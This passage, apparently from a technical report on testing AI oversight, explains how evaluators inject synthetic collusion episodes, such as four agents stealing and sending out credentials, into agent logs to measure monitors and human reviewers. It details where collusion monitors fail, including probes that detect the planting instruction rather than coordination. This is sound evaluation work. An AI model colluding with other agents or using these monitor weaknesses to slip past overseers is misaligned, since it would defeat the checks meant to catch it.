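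1. **Measure the background.** ID2T reads the recording packet by packet (a packet is a small unit of network data). It collects the traffic of each computer, the protocols and ports in use, and the typical gaps between packets.
2. **Generate the attack.** The user chooses the attack and can set details such as the attacker, the victim and the position in the recording. ID2T uses its measurements to make the rest fit. For example, a simulated scan for open ports can find the ports that were really open on the victim's computer.
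3. **Merge the two.** ID2T puts the attack packets and the real packets in order of their timestamps.
4. **Write the labels.** A separate file lists each attack with its start and end times.

For AI agents, the measurements might include the time between steps, the length of messages, the choice of tools and the share of tool calls that fail. Suppose real agents wait an average of 8 seconds between calls and 4% of their calls fail, while agents in a quiet sandbox wait 2 seconds and see no failures. It would be better to slow down the sandbox's tools and make some calls fail while the agents are working than to edit the finished log, because the agents would react to the delays and failures as they normally do, by retrying, complaining or changing their plans.

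Evaluators can also make an injected episode match the background too closely. If stealing credentials requires four agents to exchange more messages than usual, cutting their messages to the normal number would remove a clue that an organic episode would contain, and estimated recall would be too low. ID2T copies the background's properties only where a real attack would be expected to share them. For agents, session numbers should always use the background's format, but the attack should determine how many messages the agents exchange.

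Garcia Cordero and colleagues say that this approach is sufficient for attacks that don't change the state of the network, such as scans and most attempted break-ins. ID2T only approximates attacks that change how other traffic flows, such as flooding a server with requests until it slows down for all users. It also can't label attacks that were already in the recording, though its statistics may help a user spot them.

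### Making the logs of a whole group agree

Coordinated episodes leave traces in many places, and every trace must be consistent with the others. The table shows one handover in the credential theft, in which agent C saves its summary at 8:00 and agent D sends it out at 15:00. Agent E takes no part, but it counts the files in the shared folder every day at noon.

| Log | What the episode requires | Example of a mistake |
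|---|---|---|
| Agent C's session | C saves the summary at 8:00 | C's session had ended at 7:30 |
| File server | A new file with C as its author | A list of the folder at 9:00 omits the file |
| Agent D's session | D opens the file, then sends it | D opens the file before C has saved it |
| Network gateway | An outgoing transfer at 15:00 | The transfer is smaller than the file |
| Agent E's session | E counts one more file than before | E's count stays the same |

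The clocks of different systems rarely agree exactly. If the file server's clock runs 40 seconds behind the agents' own log in the real data, its injected entries should have the same offset. Evaluators can measure the offset from real events that both systems recorded. D also needs the same account name in every log, and each added entry needs a number that fits the sequence. If the log numbers its entries consecutively, evaluators have to renumber everything after the insertion.

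Inserting events into an agent's transcript is harder than it was in ADAMS, where the red team could add a few file accesses to an employee's records and leave the rest alone. A language-model agent chooses each step after reading the earlier ones, so if evaluators insert the theft into the middle of C's session, C's later messages will show no knowledge of it.

Evaluators can avoid this by giving the theft its own session, if real agents often run several. They can also copy C's session into a sandbox up to the point of insertion, let C continue in its new role, and replace the rest of the real session with the result. This produces a coherent transcript but discards real work that other agents may have used, so it suits sessions that were about to end.

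Bystanders may react too. Changing E's count from 12 files to 13 is easy, but if E might have opened the extra file and asked C about it, evaluators have to run E again with the file present to find out. Choosing a folder that no bystander reads takes less work. But if evaluators always do this, every injected episode will be in a folder that no bystander reads, and the detector may catch such episodes more or less often than others.

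The added work also takes up capacity. Suppose a project's agents make 2,000 tool calls in an hour, the system allows 2,100, and the theft adds 150. The edited log would show 50 more calls than the system permits. Garcia Cordero and colleagues describe an older network tool, FLAME, that could imitate attacks that cause congestion by removing real traffic as well as adding synthetic traffic. Evaluators of agents could similarly delay 50 of the real calls, but would need to update any hourly totals or bills in other logs. Such effects were negligible in ADAMS because its additions were so small.

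### A copy of the logs or the live stream

ADAMS inserted its attacks into a copy of the company's data in a closed testbed, where a mistake could not disrupt the company. Evaluators can also score the same copy with and without the injected episodes. If a group triggers an alarm without the episode, the same alarm with the episode should not count as a detection. However, the operator must store a second set of sensitive logs, perhaps for longer than its retention limit allows. The test also measures only the classifier, not the reviewers, because no one responds to the alarms.

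Injecting into the live stream also tests the later stages, but only those after the point of insertion. If evaluators feed entries straight into the classifier, they won't find out that the logging system has stopped recording some agents. For the most complete test, evaluators would run the agents in the real environment, with fake credentials to steal and an outside address that the evaluators control. This is also the riskiest option, since uninvolved agents could join in, report the theft or change their own work in response. The evaluators would need a way to stop the test immediately.

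An operator can combine the two methods, using a copy for most episodes and the live stream for a few. Suppose the classifier flags 80 of 100 episodes in the copy. Evaluators then inject more episodes of the same kinds into the live stream until the classifier has flagged 20, and reviewers escalate 11 of those. The estimated recall of the whole pipeline is 80% × 55%, or 44%. The 55% is rough because it is based on only 20 episodes, but reviewers had to check only those 20 instead of all 80 flagged in the copy.

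### The answer key and blind tests

An answer key for coordinated episodes needs more detail than ID2T's list of attacks and times. It should identify every injected or altered entry, the episode it belongs to, and the role of each agent, including unwitting helpers and agents that refused to take part. Evaluators should store the key where neither the detector nor the operator's agents can read it. Before the test, they can also give an independent person a digital fingerprint of the file, which that person can later use to confirm that nobody has changed the key.

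Reviewers should not know which cases are injected, because they might examine a suspected test more carefully than an ordinary alarm. LIGO, a pair of American observatories that look for gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space), ran a blind test of both its instruments and its scientists' judgement. In September 2010, a small team secretly moved the mirrors in the detectors to imitate a wave. The other scientists analysed the signal for about six months and drafted a paper before the team revealed, in March 2011, that the signal was artificial.

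Blind tests can also make people doubt real events. When LIGO recorded its first gravitational wave in September 2015, the scientists had to rule out another secret injection before they could trust the signal. They had time to check, but someone responding to an apparent credential theft may have only minutes. That person could let a real attack continue because they assume it is a test, or shut down agents doing useful work in response to a test.

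One solution is to tell responders that tests take place, but not when, and to keep someone on call who can look up which cases are injected. Before doing anything disruptive, the responder records a verdict and the action they would take, then asks that person whether the case is injected. The verdict still counts as a blind result because the responder recorded it before asking. If no answer comes within a few minutes, the responder treats the case as real.

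After the test, evaluators should remove injected entries from any data that the detector will learn from. Otherwise the detector may learn to recognise the evaluators' style, and its next recall estimate will be too high. An operator that trains its agents on their own logs should remove the entries from that data too, to avoid teaching the agents to collude.

The same applies to baselines, the records of normal activity against which a detector judges new activity. PRODIGAL used a rolling four-week baseline in its environment without inserted attacks. Suppose an agent normally reads 100 files a day and an injected episode raises this to 500 on 5 of the 28 days. If those days stay in the baseline, the average rises to about 171. If the agent then read 300 files a day in an organic attack, that would appear to be less than twice its normal rate instead of three times.

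## Choosing how many episodes to inject and how often

Evaluators must choose how many episodes to inject in total and how many to inject each week. The total determines how precise the recall estimate is. The weekly number determines the injection rate (the share of groups scored in a period that are injected), and therefore how much the test disturbs the system being measured. A hundred episodes give about the same precision whether they are injected over five weeks or two years, but the faster schedule can change how the detector and its reviewers behave.

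### Precision and the number of episodes

In the running example, the classifier flags 80 of 100 injected episodes. Another 100 episodes of the same kinds might have produced 75 or 84 catches, so evaluators should report a range for recall. The Wilson interval is a good choice because it still works when the detector catches nearly everything, whereas the simplest textbook formula then gives a range of almost zero width. It is

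(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught, n is the number of injected episodes, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 100, this becomes (0.819 ± 0.081) / 1.038, or about 0.71 to 0.87.

| Injected | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 0.61 to 0.91 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 200 | 160 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
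| 400 | 320 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many episodes. Whether the extra episodes are worth injecting depends on the decision the operator has to make. If the operator only needs to know that recall is above 50%, 25 episodes would be enough here. If it wants to know whether a new version of the classifier has raised recall from 80% to 85%, 400 episodes for each version would barely be enough.

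Comparing two versions of a detector takes far fewer episodes if both score the same ones, because evaluators can then compare just the episodes where the results differ. Suppose that out of 200 episodes, the new version catches 12 that the old one missed and misses 2 that the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time.

A detector with a true recall of 90% has a 4% chance of catching 30 episodes out of 30, so a perfect score on 30 episodes still allows a miss rate of nearly 10%. As a rule of thumb, a detector that misses none of n episodes could still have a miss rate as high as 3/n. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 1% of attacks therefore takes about 300 episodes with no misses.

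### New templates or new variants

These calculations assume that episodes are independent tests of the detector, but episodes made from the same template (a single attack design) are not. A detector that misses one credential theft will probably miss the same theft with different agents and file names.

The within-template correlation, ρ, measures how similar the detector's results are across variants of the same template. It is 0 if two variants are no more likely to have the same result than two unrelated episodes, and 1 if the detector always catches either all of a template's variants or none. At 80% recall, two unrelated episodes have the same result (both caught or both missed) 68% of the time. If ρ is 0.5, this rises to 84% for two variants of one template.

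With m variants per template, the design effect is the factor by which the correlation reduces the value of the sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If the 100 episodes come from 20 templates with 5 variants each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 100 episodes then give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens from 0.71–0.87 to 0.64–0.90. The next table shows other combinations of templates and variants that make 100 episodes, with the same correlation and 80 catches.

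| Templates | Variants of each | Effective number of episodes | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 2 | 67 | 0.69 to 0.88 |
| 20 | 5 | 33 | 0.64 to 0.90 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 0.57 to 0.92 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 0.48 to 0.94 |

Adding variants of the same templates soon helps very little. With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.5, even thousands of variants would be equivalent to no more than 40 independent episodes (20 / 0.5). Suppose evaluators have five variants of each template and can inject 20 more episodes. Adding a sixth variant of each template raises the effective number of episodes from 33 to 34, while adding four new templates with five variants each raises it to 40.

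New templates cost more, however, since somebody has to design each attack. For a fixed budget, the best number of variants per template is

m = √((cost of designing a template / cost of making one variant) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

If designing a template takes 16 hours and making a variant takes one, the best number of variants per template is 12 when ρ is 0.1, 4 when ρ is 0.5, and between 1 and 2 when ρ is 0.9. Evaluators who already have more variants per template than this should spend their time on new templates.

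Evidence from ADAMS, the insider-threat programme, suggests that the correlation can vary a lot. The variants of the screenshot scheme described earlier did not all have the same result. Changing the scripts also mattered. Young and colleagues report eight months of tests with 27 cases from 13 scenarios, in which the monthly AUC of PRODIGAL's combined score ranged from 0.72 to 0.90. The background also changed each month, so the scripts may not explain the whole range. Senator and colleagues conclude that such experiments have to be repeated with different inserted attacks.

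Evaluators can estimate ρ from a first batch of results by comparing pairs of variants from the same template. If 84% of the pairs have the same result and 68% would by chance, then ρ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. If the detector catches everything, this method doesn't work, and it is safer to assume a high correlation. With a high correlation, 30 catches from 6 templates are much weaker evidence than 30 catches from 30 templates.

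### When the injection rate doesn't matter

Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 groups a week, one at a time, and raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds 3. An injected group gets the same score whether the evaluators inject 4 other episodes that week or 400. Recall is therefore the same on average however often they inject, and injecting more often only produces the estimate sooner.

This holds only if the threshold is fixed, the groups are independent and nobody downstream reacts to the number of alarms. Real systems often break at least one of these conditions.

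### Alert quotas and crowding out

Many systems send reviewers a fixed number of cases because reviewers have limited time. Partly for this reason, Senator and colleagues counted how many inserted attacks PRODIGAL ranked near the top.

Suppose the system escalates the 10 highest-scoring of its 10,000 groups each week. If evaluators inject 30 episodes a week, the system can catch at most 10, so measured recall cannot exceed one third even if the classifier ranks every attack above every harmless group. The injected episodes can also push organic ones out of the top 10. With 5 injections a week, all of them could fit in the top 10, so measured recall could reach 100%. The same problems arise if the threshold adjusts to keep the number of alarms constant.

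The same limit applied to the ADAMS results. The September data contained 98 attack days, so a perfect detector could have placed only 51% of them in the top 50. Recall in the top 50 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks the data contained.

Even 5 injected episodes a week can push real groups out of review. If 4 of them reach the top 10, they displace 4 real groups, and reviewers won't read an organic episode that would have ranked between seventh and tenth. The operator can prevent this by adding a review place for each injected episode in the top 10, so that reviewers still read 10 real groups. Evaluators working in a copy of the logs can avoid competition altogether by ranking each injected episode against only the real groups.

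### Merged groups and shifting baselines

Some classifiers first group agents, for example by their messages and shared files. If two injected episodes use the same folder or outside address, the classifier may treat them as a single group.

Merging can make both episodes easier to catch. Suppose 24 agents share a project, and the scan statistic from the first section has an alarm threshold of 3. One injected episode with four members who each score 1.5, while everyone else scores 0, gives a statistic of 2.7 and no alarm. Two such episodes in the same project give eight agents scoring 1.5 and a statistic of 3.5, so the detector catches both episodes when it would have missed either one alone.

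The catch rule can also count that alarm as two misses. If the rule allows at most three agents from outside the episode, an alarm that names all eight agents fails for both four-member episodes, because each time the other four are outsiders.

Such collisions become much more common at higher injection rates because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of episodes. If evaluators place episodes at random among 500 projects, the chance that at least two share a project in a given week is about 2% with 5 episodes and 59% with 30. Evaluators can avoid collisions by allowing only one injected episode per project at a time and never reusing folders, accounts or outside addresses.

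Injected activity can also distort the detector's baselines. In the earlier file-reading example, five injected days raised the agent's average, and they raise the standard deviation even more. If the agent normally averages 100 files a day with a standard deviation of 20, the injected days raise the standard deviation to about 154. A later attack that reads 300 files in a day would then be less than one standard deviation above average, instead of ten.

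Young and colleagues warn that real insiders can hide in a similar way, by adopting malicious behaviour gradually until it looks normal. In ADAMS, the red team did not reuse an employee after that person's scenario ended. If evaluators of AI agents cannot remove injected entries from the baseline, they should likewise use each agent at most once per baseline period. With four members per episode, 5 injections a week require 80 different agents over four weeks, and 30 a week require 480.

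### Precision inflated by injected attacks

Precision rises with the injection rate even when the classifier and its threshold stay the same. Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and raises 20 false alarms a week, and one organic episode occurs every two weeks. On average, the classifier catches 0.4 organic episodes a week.

| Injected per week | Injected episodes caught | Organic episodes caught | False alarms | Apparent precision |
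|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 20 | 2% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 20 | 18% |
| 30 | 24 | 0.4 | 20 | 55% |

Only the 2% figure matches the operator's real situation. Evaluators should use the answer key to remove injected cases before they calculate precision. Reviewers in a blind test can't remove these cases, so at 30 injections a week, more than half of the alarms they see are attacks.

### How rarity affects human reviewers

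Psychologists have found that people miss more targets in visual searches when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. In the last table, attacks make up 2% and 55% of the alarms, which is close to the study's 1% and 50%.

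Other researchers disputed how general the effect is. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of the misses to haste. People who rarely see a target get used to pressing "no" quickly, and participants caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, however, letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes a test with medical images in which rarity did not increase misses, even among novices, perhaps because the task was relatively easy.

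The combined evidence supports the effect, but its size seems uncertain. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and few studies tested targets rarer than 1%.

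*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes the test that most resembles injection. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. The cases had fictitious names and histories, and no radiologist reported noticing one. Radiologists were told that a case was a test if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it, and the researchers kept all the test readings out of official records.

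The slow pace kept cancer rare, although the share of screened cases with cancer rose from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The higher share of cancers may not explain the whole gap, because the laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too. For example, the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the gap, since the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real.

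The experiment also shows that a low rate produces evidence slowly. After nine months, recall on the 50 cancers was 70%, with a Wilson interval of about 56% to 81%.

Each type of target seems to have its own prevalence effect. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of search trials in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. The trials came from a baggage-search game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some rare items may also have been harder to recognise for reasons other than their rarity.

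*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with student volunteers who searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a target. When all the extra targets were the same letter, the students found that letter more often in the ordinary trials but did no better with the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often.

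These results suggest that frequent injections into agent logs would make reviewers better at catching the attacks in the templates, but not much better at catching others. If most injected episodes were credential thefts, reviewers would learn to look for those, and measured recall would rise while their ability to spot organic sabotage stayed the same. No published experiment seems to have tested this on people who review agents. A language model that judges each case separately should not be affected, since it has no record of earlier attacks.

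### Threat image projection

Airports have routinely used injection for years so that screeners see threats often enough. In threat image projection (TIP), software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require TIP and that, under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose hit rate is too low. These screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

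Screeners usually detect about 80% to 90% of projected threats, which probably overstates how many real threats they would catch. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from one airport, where the hit rate was 88%. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic, either because an object was badly placed or because no attacker would hide it there. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the hit rates useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on TIP also do better on a separate certification test.

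*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners. Differences between airports and test methods may explain much of the striking contrast with TIP. Public evidence can't show whether they do, because TIP performance data are classified, as Becker and colleagues note.

TIP may also improve detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted it detected more threats than airports that had not. In their own experiments, extra trials helped even when the students received no feedback, which suggests the main cause was seeing more targets. Adding feedback raised accuracy further. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback on every trial made people more reluctant to report rare targets. The two findings are compatible because feedback after every ordinary trial mostly confirms that nothing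 was there, while feedback on injected trials draws attention to targets.

An operator of AI agents therefore has to decide whether to inject episodes temporarily or permanently. If it injects them all year, its reviewers' improved performance is their normal performance, at least on the kinds of attack it injects. If it stops after one quarter, recall may fall, and the estimate from that quarter will then be too high.

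### Choosing a rate

ADAMS offers a rough starting point. Its red team inserted attacks into about 0.2% of users and 0.08% of user-days. For a classifier that scores 10,000 groups a week, those percentages would mean 20 or 8 injections, depending on which unit the operator copies. The rate was lower in October 2012, when the 44 attack days were about 0.03% of the total. ADAMS used a copy of the logs, so its injections could not crowd out live cases. An operator that tests live reviewers may need a much lower rate.

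The following procedure starts with the precision that the operator needs and then slows the test down as far as the system requires.

1. **Set the total.** Choose an acceptable interval for recall, guess the within-template correlation, and work out the number of templates and variants.
2. **Find where cases affect one another.** Check for quotas, moving thresholds, baselines, rules that merge groups, and human reviewers.
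3. **Set a limit for each.** With 10 review places and no extra ones, the operator might let injected cases fill at most 4. At 80% recall, that allows about 5 injections a week. One injected episode per project and one use of each agent per baseline period may lower the limit further.
4. **Use the lowest limit and calculate the duration.** At 5 a week, 100 episodes take 20 weeks. If that is too long, most of the episodes can go into a copy of the logs.
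5. **Run a pilot at more than one rate.** If the results change with the rate, choose a lower one or fix the cause.

A pilot on copies of the logs can test the automated stages quickly. Evaluators inject 30 episodes in batches of 5 into six copies of one week of logs, then inject all 30 into a seventh copy in the same positions. If the classifier catches 24 episodes in the small batches and only 10 when all 30 are together, a quota is probably limiting recall. If it catches 27 together, some groups may have merged. To test the effect on baselines, evaluators also need to score the weeks that follow.

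Testing human reviewers requires a live pilot, which takes much longer. Over 24 weeks, an operator could run three four-week blocks with 3 injections a week and three with 12, in random order. It would add review slots so that reviewers still read every real alarm. Using the figures from the precision example, attacks would make up about 12% of alarms at the lower rate and 33% at the higher rate. Reviewers would see about 29 injected attacks in total at the lower rate and 115 at the higher rate.

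The evaluators should also inject some legitimate group work, as Evans and colleagues did with healthy mammograms. If reviewers escalate more of both the attacks and the harmless cases in the busy blocks, they have probably become more willing to escalate rather than better at telling the two apart.

With these numbers, a difference in reviewer recall of less than about 18 percentage points could be due to chance. The gap between the clinic and the laboratory in the mammography study was also 18 points, so the pilot could easily miss an effect of that size. Even if recall is similar at the two rates, it is probably an overestimate, because attacks were still far more common in the quiet blocks than they would be without injections.

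## Evidence that injected cases can give themselves away

An injected episode can carry artifacts, which are traces of how evaluators made or inserted it and which an organic episode would not have. If the detector reacts to an artifact, it catches episodes it would otherwise miss, and estimated recall is too high. Suppose the classifier in the running example would catch 50 of the 100 episodes from the agents' behaviour alone, and an artifact gives away 60% of the other 50. The classifier then catches 80, and evaluators can't tell from that total that 30 of the catches depended on the artifact. Injecting more episodes of the same kind narrows the interval around the estimate but doesn't correct the error.

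A classifier trained on synthetic attacks may have learned their artifacts too. An anomaly detector can react to artifacts even if it has never seen an injected episode, because it learns only what normal activity looks like and flags anything unusual, including an odd date format.

### Five sources of artifacts

The table uses the credential theft by agents A to D.

| Source | Example | Why an organic episode would usually lack it |
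|---|---|---|
| The instruction to the agents | C's transcript contains an order to help with the theft | Nobody told the agents to steal |
| The generator's style | The four agents' messages are longer and tidier than usual | The agents write as they always do |
| The insertion | The added entries lack a field that the logging system normally fills in | Every entry comes from the same system |
| The group's shape | All four agents message one another within ten minutes | Real cooperation tends to be patchier |
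| The outcome | Every injected theft ends with a transfer to the same test address | Targets vary, and many attempts never get that far |

An instruction in an injected case is an artifact when the operator wants to know how well the detector catches agents that start colluding without being told to. It is not always an artifact, because an outsider who hijacks an agent may also plant an instruction.

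### The instruction

The clearest evidence on instructions comes from tests of collusion monitors. Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees of three to eight members that choose between two options, only one of which the evidence supports. The 50 scenarios cover subjects such as medical ethics, hiring and auditing. In a second task, a review board decides whether to accept a program change that hides a flaw, such as a missing access check. The main comparison is between 1,000 committee episodes with a collusion attempt and 1,900 harmless ones. The code-review task adds 1,476 episodes.

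In 300 of the harmless committee episodes, agents receive the collusion instruction and refuse it. In earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a monitor could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction.

The results use AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the ADAMS results, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If three colluders score 5, 4 and 2 and two refusers score 3 and 1, the colluder scores higher in five of the six colluder-refuser pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC also depends on the comparison group. If the same three colluders are compared with ordinary agents who all score 0, it is 1.

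| Detector | Colluders against ordinary agents | Colluders against refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from the NARCBench benchmark | close to 1 (whole groups, in its original test) | 0.46 |
| Rebuilt version of the AcMAS detector | 0.930 | 0.568 |
| Four surface features, such as message length | 0.883 | 0.542 |

All three detectors seem to work well when telling colluders from ordinary agents, but they do little or no better than guessing when telling colluders from refusers. AcMAS flags agents whose internal activations differ from those of normal agents. At its own threshold, the rebuilt version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but only 19% of ordinary agents. It also flagged 76% of agents that had a private instruction to coordinate for an honest reason.

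Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, with refusers among its harmless examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. However, the refusers introduced a new artifact, because each refuser's prompt contained an extra sentence about declining, and the probe could succeed just by checking for it. When they scored the same messages again without the instruction or the private discussion, the AUROC fell to 0.61.

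Part of that drop may instead have occurred because the probe was not trained on colluders' messages in such a stripped-down context. The drop was also smaller in other tests, where the AUROC without the instruction was 0.75 on code review, and 0.77 and 0.80 for two other models on the committee task. Most of the signal, but not all of it, therefore seems to come from the instruction.

A second test supports the same interpretation without changing the context. Some colluders received the instruction but neither agreed to a deal in private nor voted for the target option. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the probe flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% when colluders acted on the instruction and 5% when agents refused.

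The instruction also distorts the measured detection delay. A live version of the monitor typically raised its alarm in the same round that the instruction arrived. An evaluator who measured delay from that round would report almost instant detection, but an organic episode may have no such instruction to measure from.

Probes can still detect collusion when no prompt mentions it. Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into the weights of some agents and gave them the same honest prompt as the other agents. The best probe separated these agents from agents trained on honest replies at an AUROC of 0.995. Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that it may have detected some other trace of the training. The alarm threshold, meant to allow 1% false alarms, did not transfer. It flagged every group with trained colluders, but also 21% to 28% of the groups without them.

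The researchers also trained a probe only on agents that had received identical prompts and chosen whether to join, so it could not learn to detect the instruction. It caught 19% of committee attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. A version also trained on several kinds of harmless agents without the collusion instruction, and on agents free to coordinate for an honest reason, caught 45%. Both are far below the best probe's 86%, which suggests that an instruction can greatly raise recall, although the probes also had different training examples.

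These monitors read the model's activations, so the figures do not transfer directly to a classifier that reads logs. But many agent logs store the prompt, so the classifier can read the instruction itself. Mohsin and Rahman tested a simple word-based classifier on the agents' prompts and private messages. It caught 49% of committee attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, while the same kind of classifier caught 20% from the agents' messages alone. An operator who deletes the prompt from the log may still leave traces of the instruction, because an agent's recorded reasoning can refer to it.

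### The generator's style

The four surface features in the table are message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size. A classifier that used only these features scored 0.883 against ordinary agents. This result applies to log-based classifiers more directly than the probe results do, since almost any log contains these features. The same classifier scored only 0.542 against refusers, so agents with a collusion instruction apparently differ from agents without one in these features, whether or not they follow the instruction.

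Research on single agents gives similar evidence. Mohsin and Rahman cite Kale and Vishwanath (2026), who studied probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Message position and length alone were enough to pass the usual test for these probes. Mohsin and Rahman also cite Li and colleagues (2026), who found that simple metadata can match a probe for a web-browsing agent.

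Repeated wording can also give away injected cases. In the first version of the committee benchmark, which lacked refusers and the other look-alikes, a probe reached an AUROC of 1.00. It scored failed attempts as high as successful ones and flagged a lone "colluder" every time, so it was not detecting coordination. The researchers then added the look-alikes, wrote every instruction in five ways, and tested each probe only on wordings it had not seen.

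Harmless agents with a private instruction also scored higher than expected when the instruction's wording was new to the probe, so a threshold set in the usual way produced more false alarms than planned. An operator who sets a threshold using one batch of harmless test cases could have the same problem with the next batch.

In agent logs, style can come from the template's writer as well as from the model that produced the messages. If one evaluator writes every script, the agents in all 100 episodes may call the stolen file a "summary" and greet each other in the same way. A language model judge might also recognise such a scenario as a test, which could make it more likely to flag the episode than an organic theft.

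### The insertion

Network security researchers found artifacts of this kind more than twenty years ago. In 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory made a widely used test dataset for DARPA, with artificial attacks and harmless background traffic that imitate five weeks on an Air Force network. Mahoney and Chan (2003) report in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* that the packets in many attacks had a time-to-live value exactly one lower than the background packets. Time to live is a counter that lets routers discard lost packets, and it has nothing to do with whether a packet is hostile. The values probably differed because the laboratory had generated attacks and background traffic on different machines, even when both carried the same address.

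Mahoney and Chan tested how much such artifacts could help a detector by building one that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It reads a single byte of each packet that opens a connection and raises an alarm if that byte has a value it never had in the attack-free training data. A version that read the third byte of the sender's address caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms, which would have been competitive with the best systems in the original 1999 evaluation.

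They then mixed the artificial data with an equal duration of real traffic from a university server. The same detector caught none of the attacks. A version that read the time-to-live value went from catching 24 attacks with 4 false alarms to catching 5 with 43.

The artificial background traffic was too regular. Its incoming connections came from only 29 addresses, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic, which had about four times as many connections. The time-to-live field took 9 values in the artificial data and 177 in the real data. Real web requests included misspelt keywords and missing characters, while the artificial ones were almost uniform. Any attack from a new address therefore stood out in the artificial data, even though a public web server routinely gets visitors from new addresses.

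More sophisticated detectors benefited too. LERAD, which learns rules about connections, caught 87 attacks in the artificial data and 30 in the mixed data, with 100 false alarms allowed in each. Mahoney and Chan also judged whether each detection had a plausible explanation, using guidelines they call somewhat subjective.

| LERAD's detections | Artificial data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| With a plausible explanation | 49 | 25 |
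| Without one | 38 | 5 |
| Total | 87 | 30 |

The second row suggests that real traffic hid most of the artifacts. The first row shows that LERAD also lost about half of its plausible detections, because harmless real traffic is often as unusual as an attack. Background traffic that is too regular can therefore inflate recall even when a detector relies on genuine signs of an attack.

Injecting episodes into real agent logs avoids the artificial background, but a small difference in format may still separate the injected entries from the rest if they come from a sandbox and the others come from the operator's own systems. Varied internet traffic hid such differences because some harmless packets had the same odd values. An operator's agents often run on the same software, so their logs are probably more uniform, and an odd value could be as visible as it was in the 1999 data.

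Later work suggests that the problem persisted. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) found that a tool for exploring network traffic could easily reveal many of the artifacts, and that the data varied extremely over time. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) reviewed 89 public datasets and reports that most contain traffic from laboratory testbeds, which tend to oversimplify real networks. It cites research by Catillo and colleagues on attacks that try to overwhelm a server, which found that many of those in public datasets would not have achieved their purpose or assumed an unrealistic set-up.

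Research on botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under common control, comes closer to injecting a coordinated episode. *Challenges in Experimenting with Botnet Detection Systems* (Aviv and Haeberlen, 2011) describes the usual test as an overlay. Researchers record a botnet in a controlled environment, often on machines they set up to be infected, and add its traffic to a recording of a real network. They usually assign the botnet's traffic to computers that already appear in the network recording.

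The two recordings may be inconsistent with each other. In the real network, computers may get new addresses every few days, while the infected test machines keep theirs for the whole recording. A detector that groups computers by their behaviour over time could respond to that difference. One recording may also contain encrypted traffic while the other has none. Aviv and Haeberlen consider such inconsistencies especially risky for detectors that use machine learning or look for deviations from a background model. They argue from examples and don't measure how much recall changes, so Mahoney and Chan's experiment remains the stronger evidence that insertion artifacts matter in practice.

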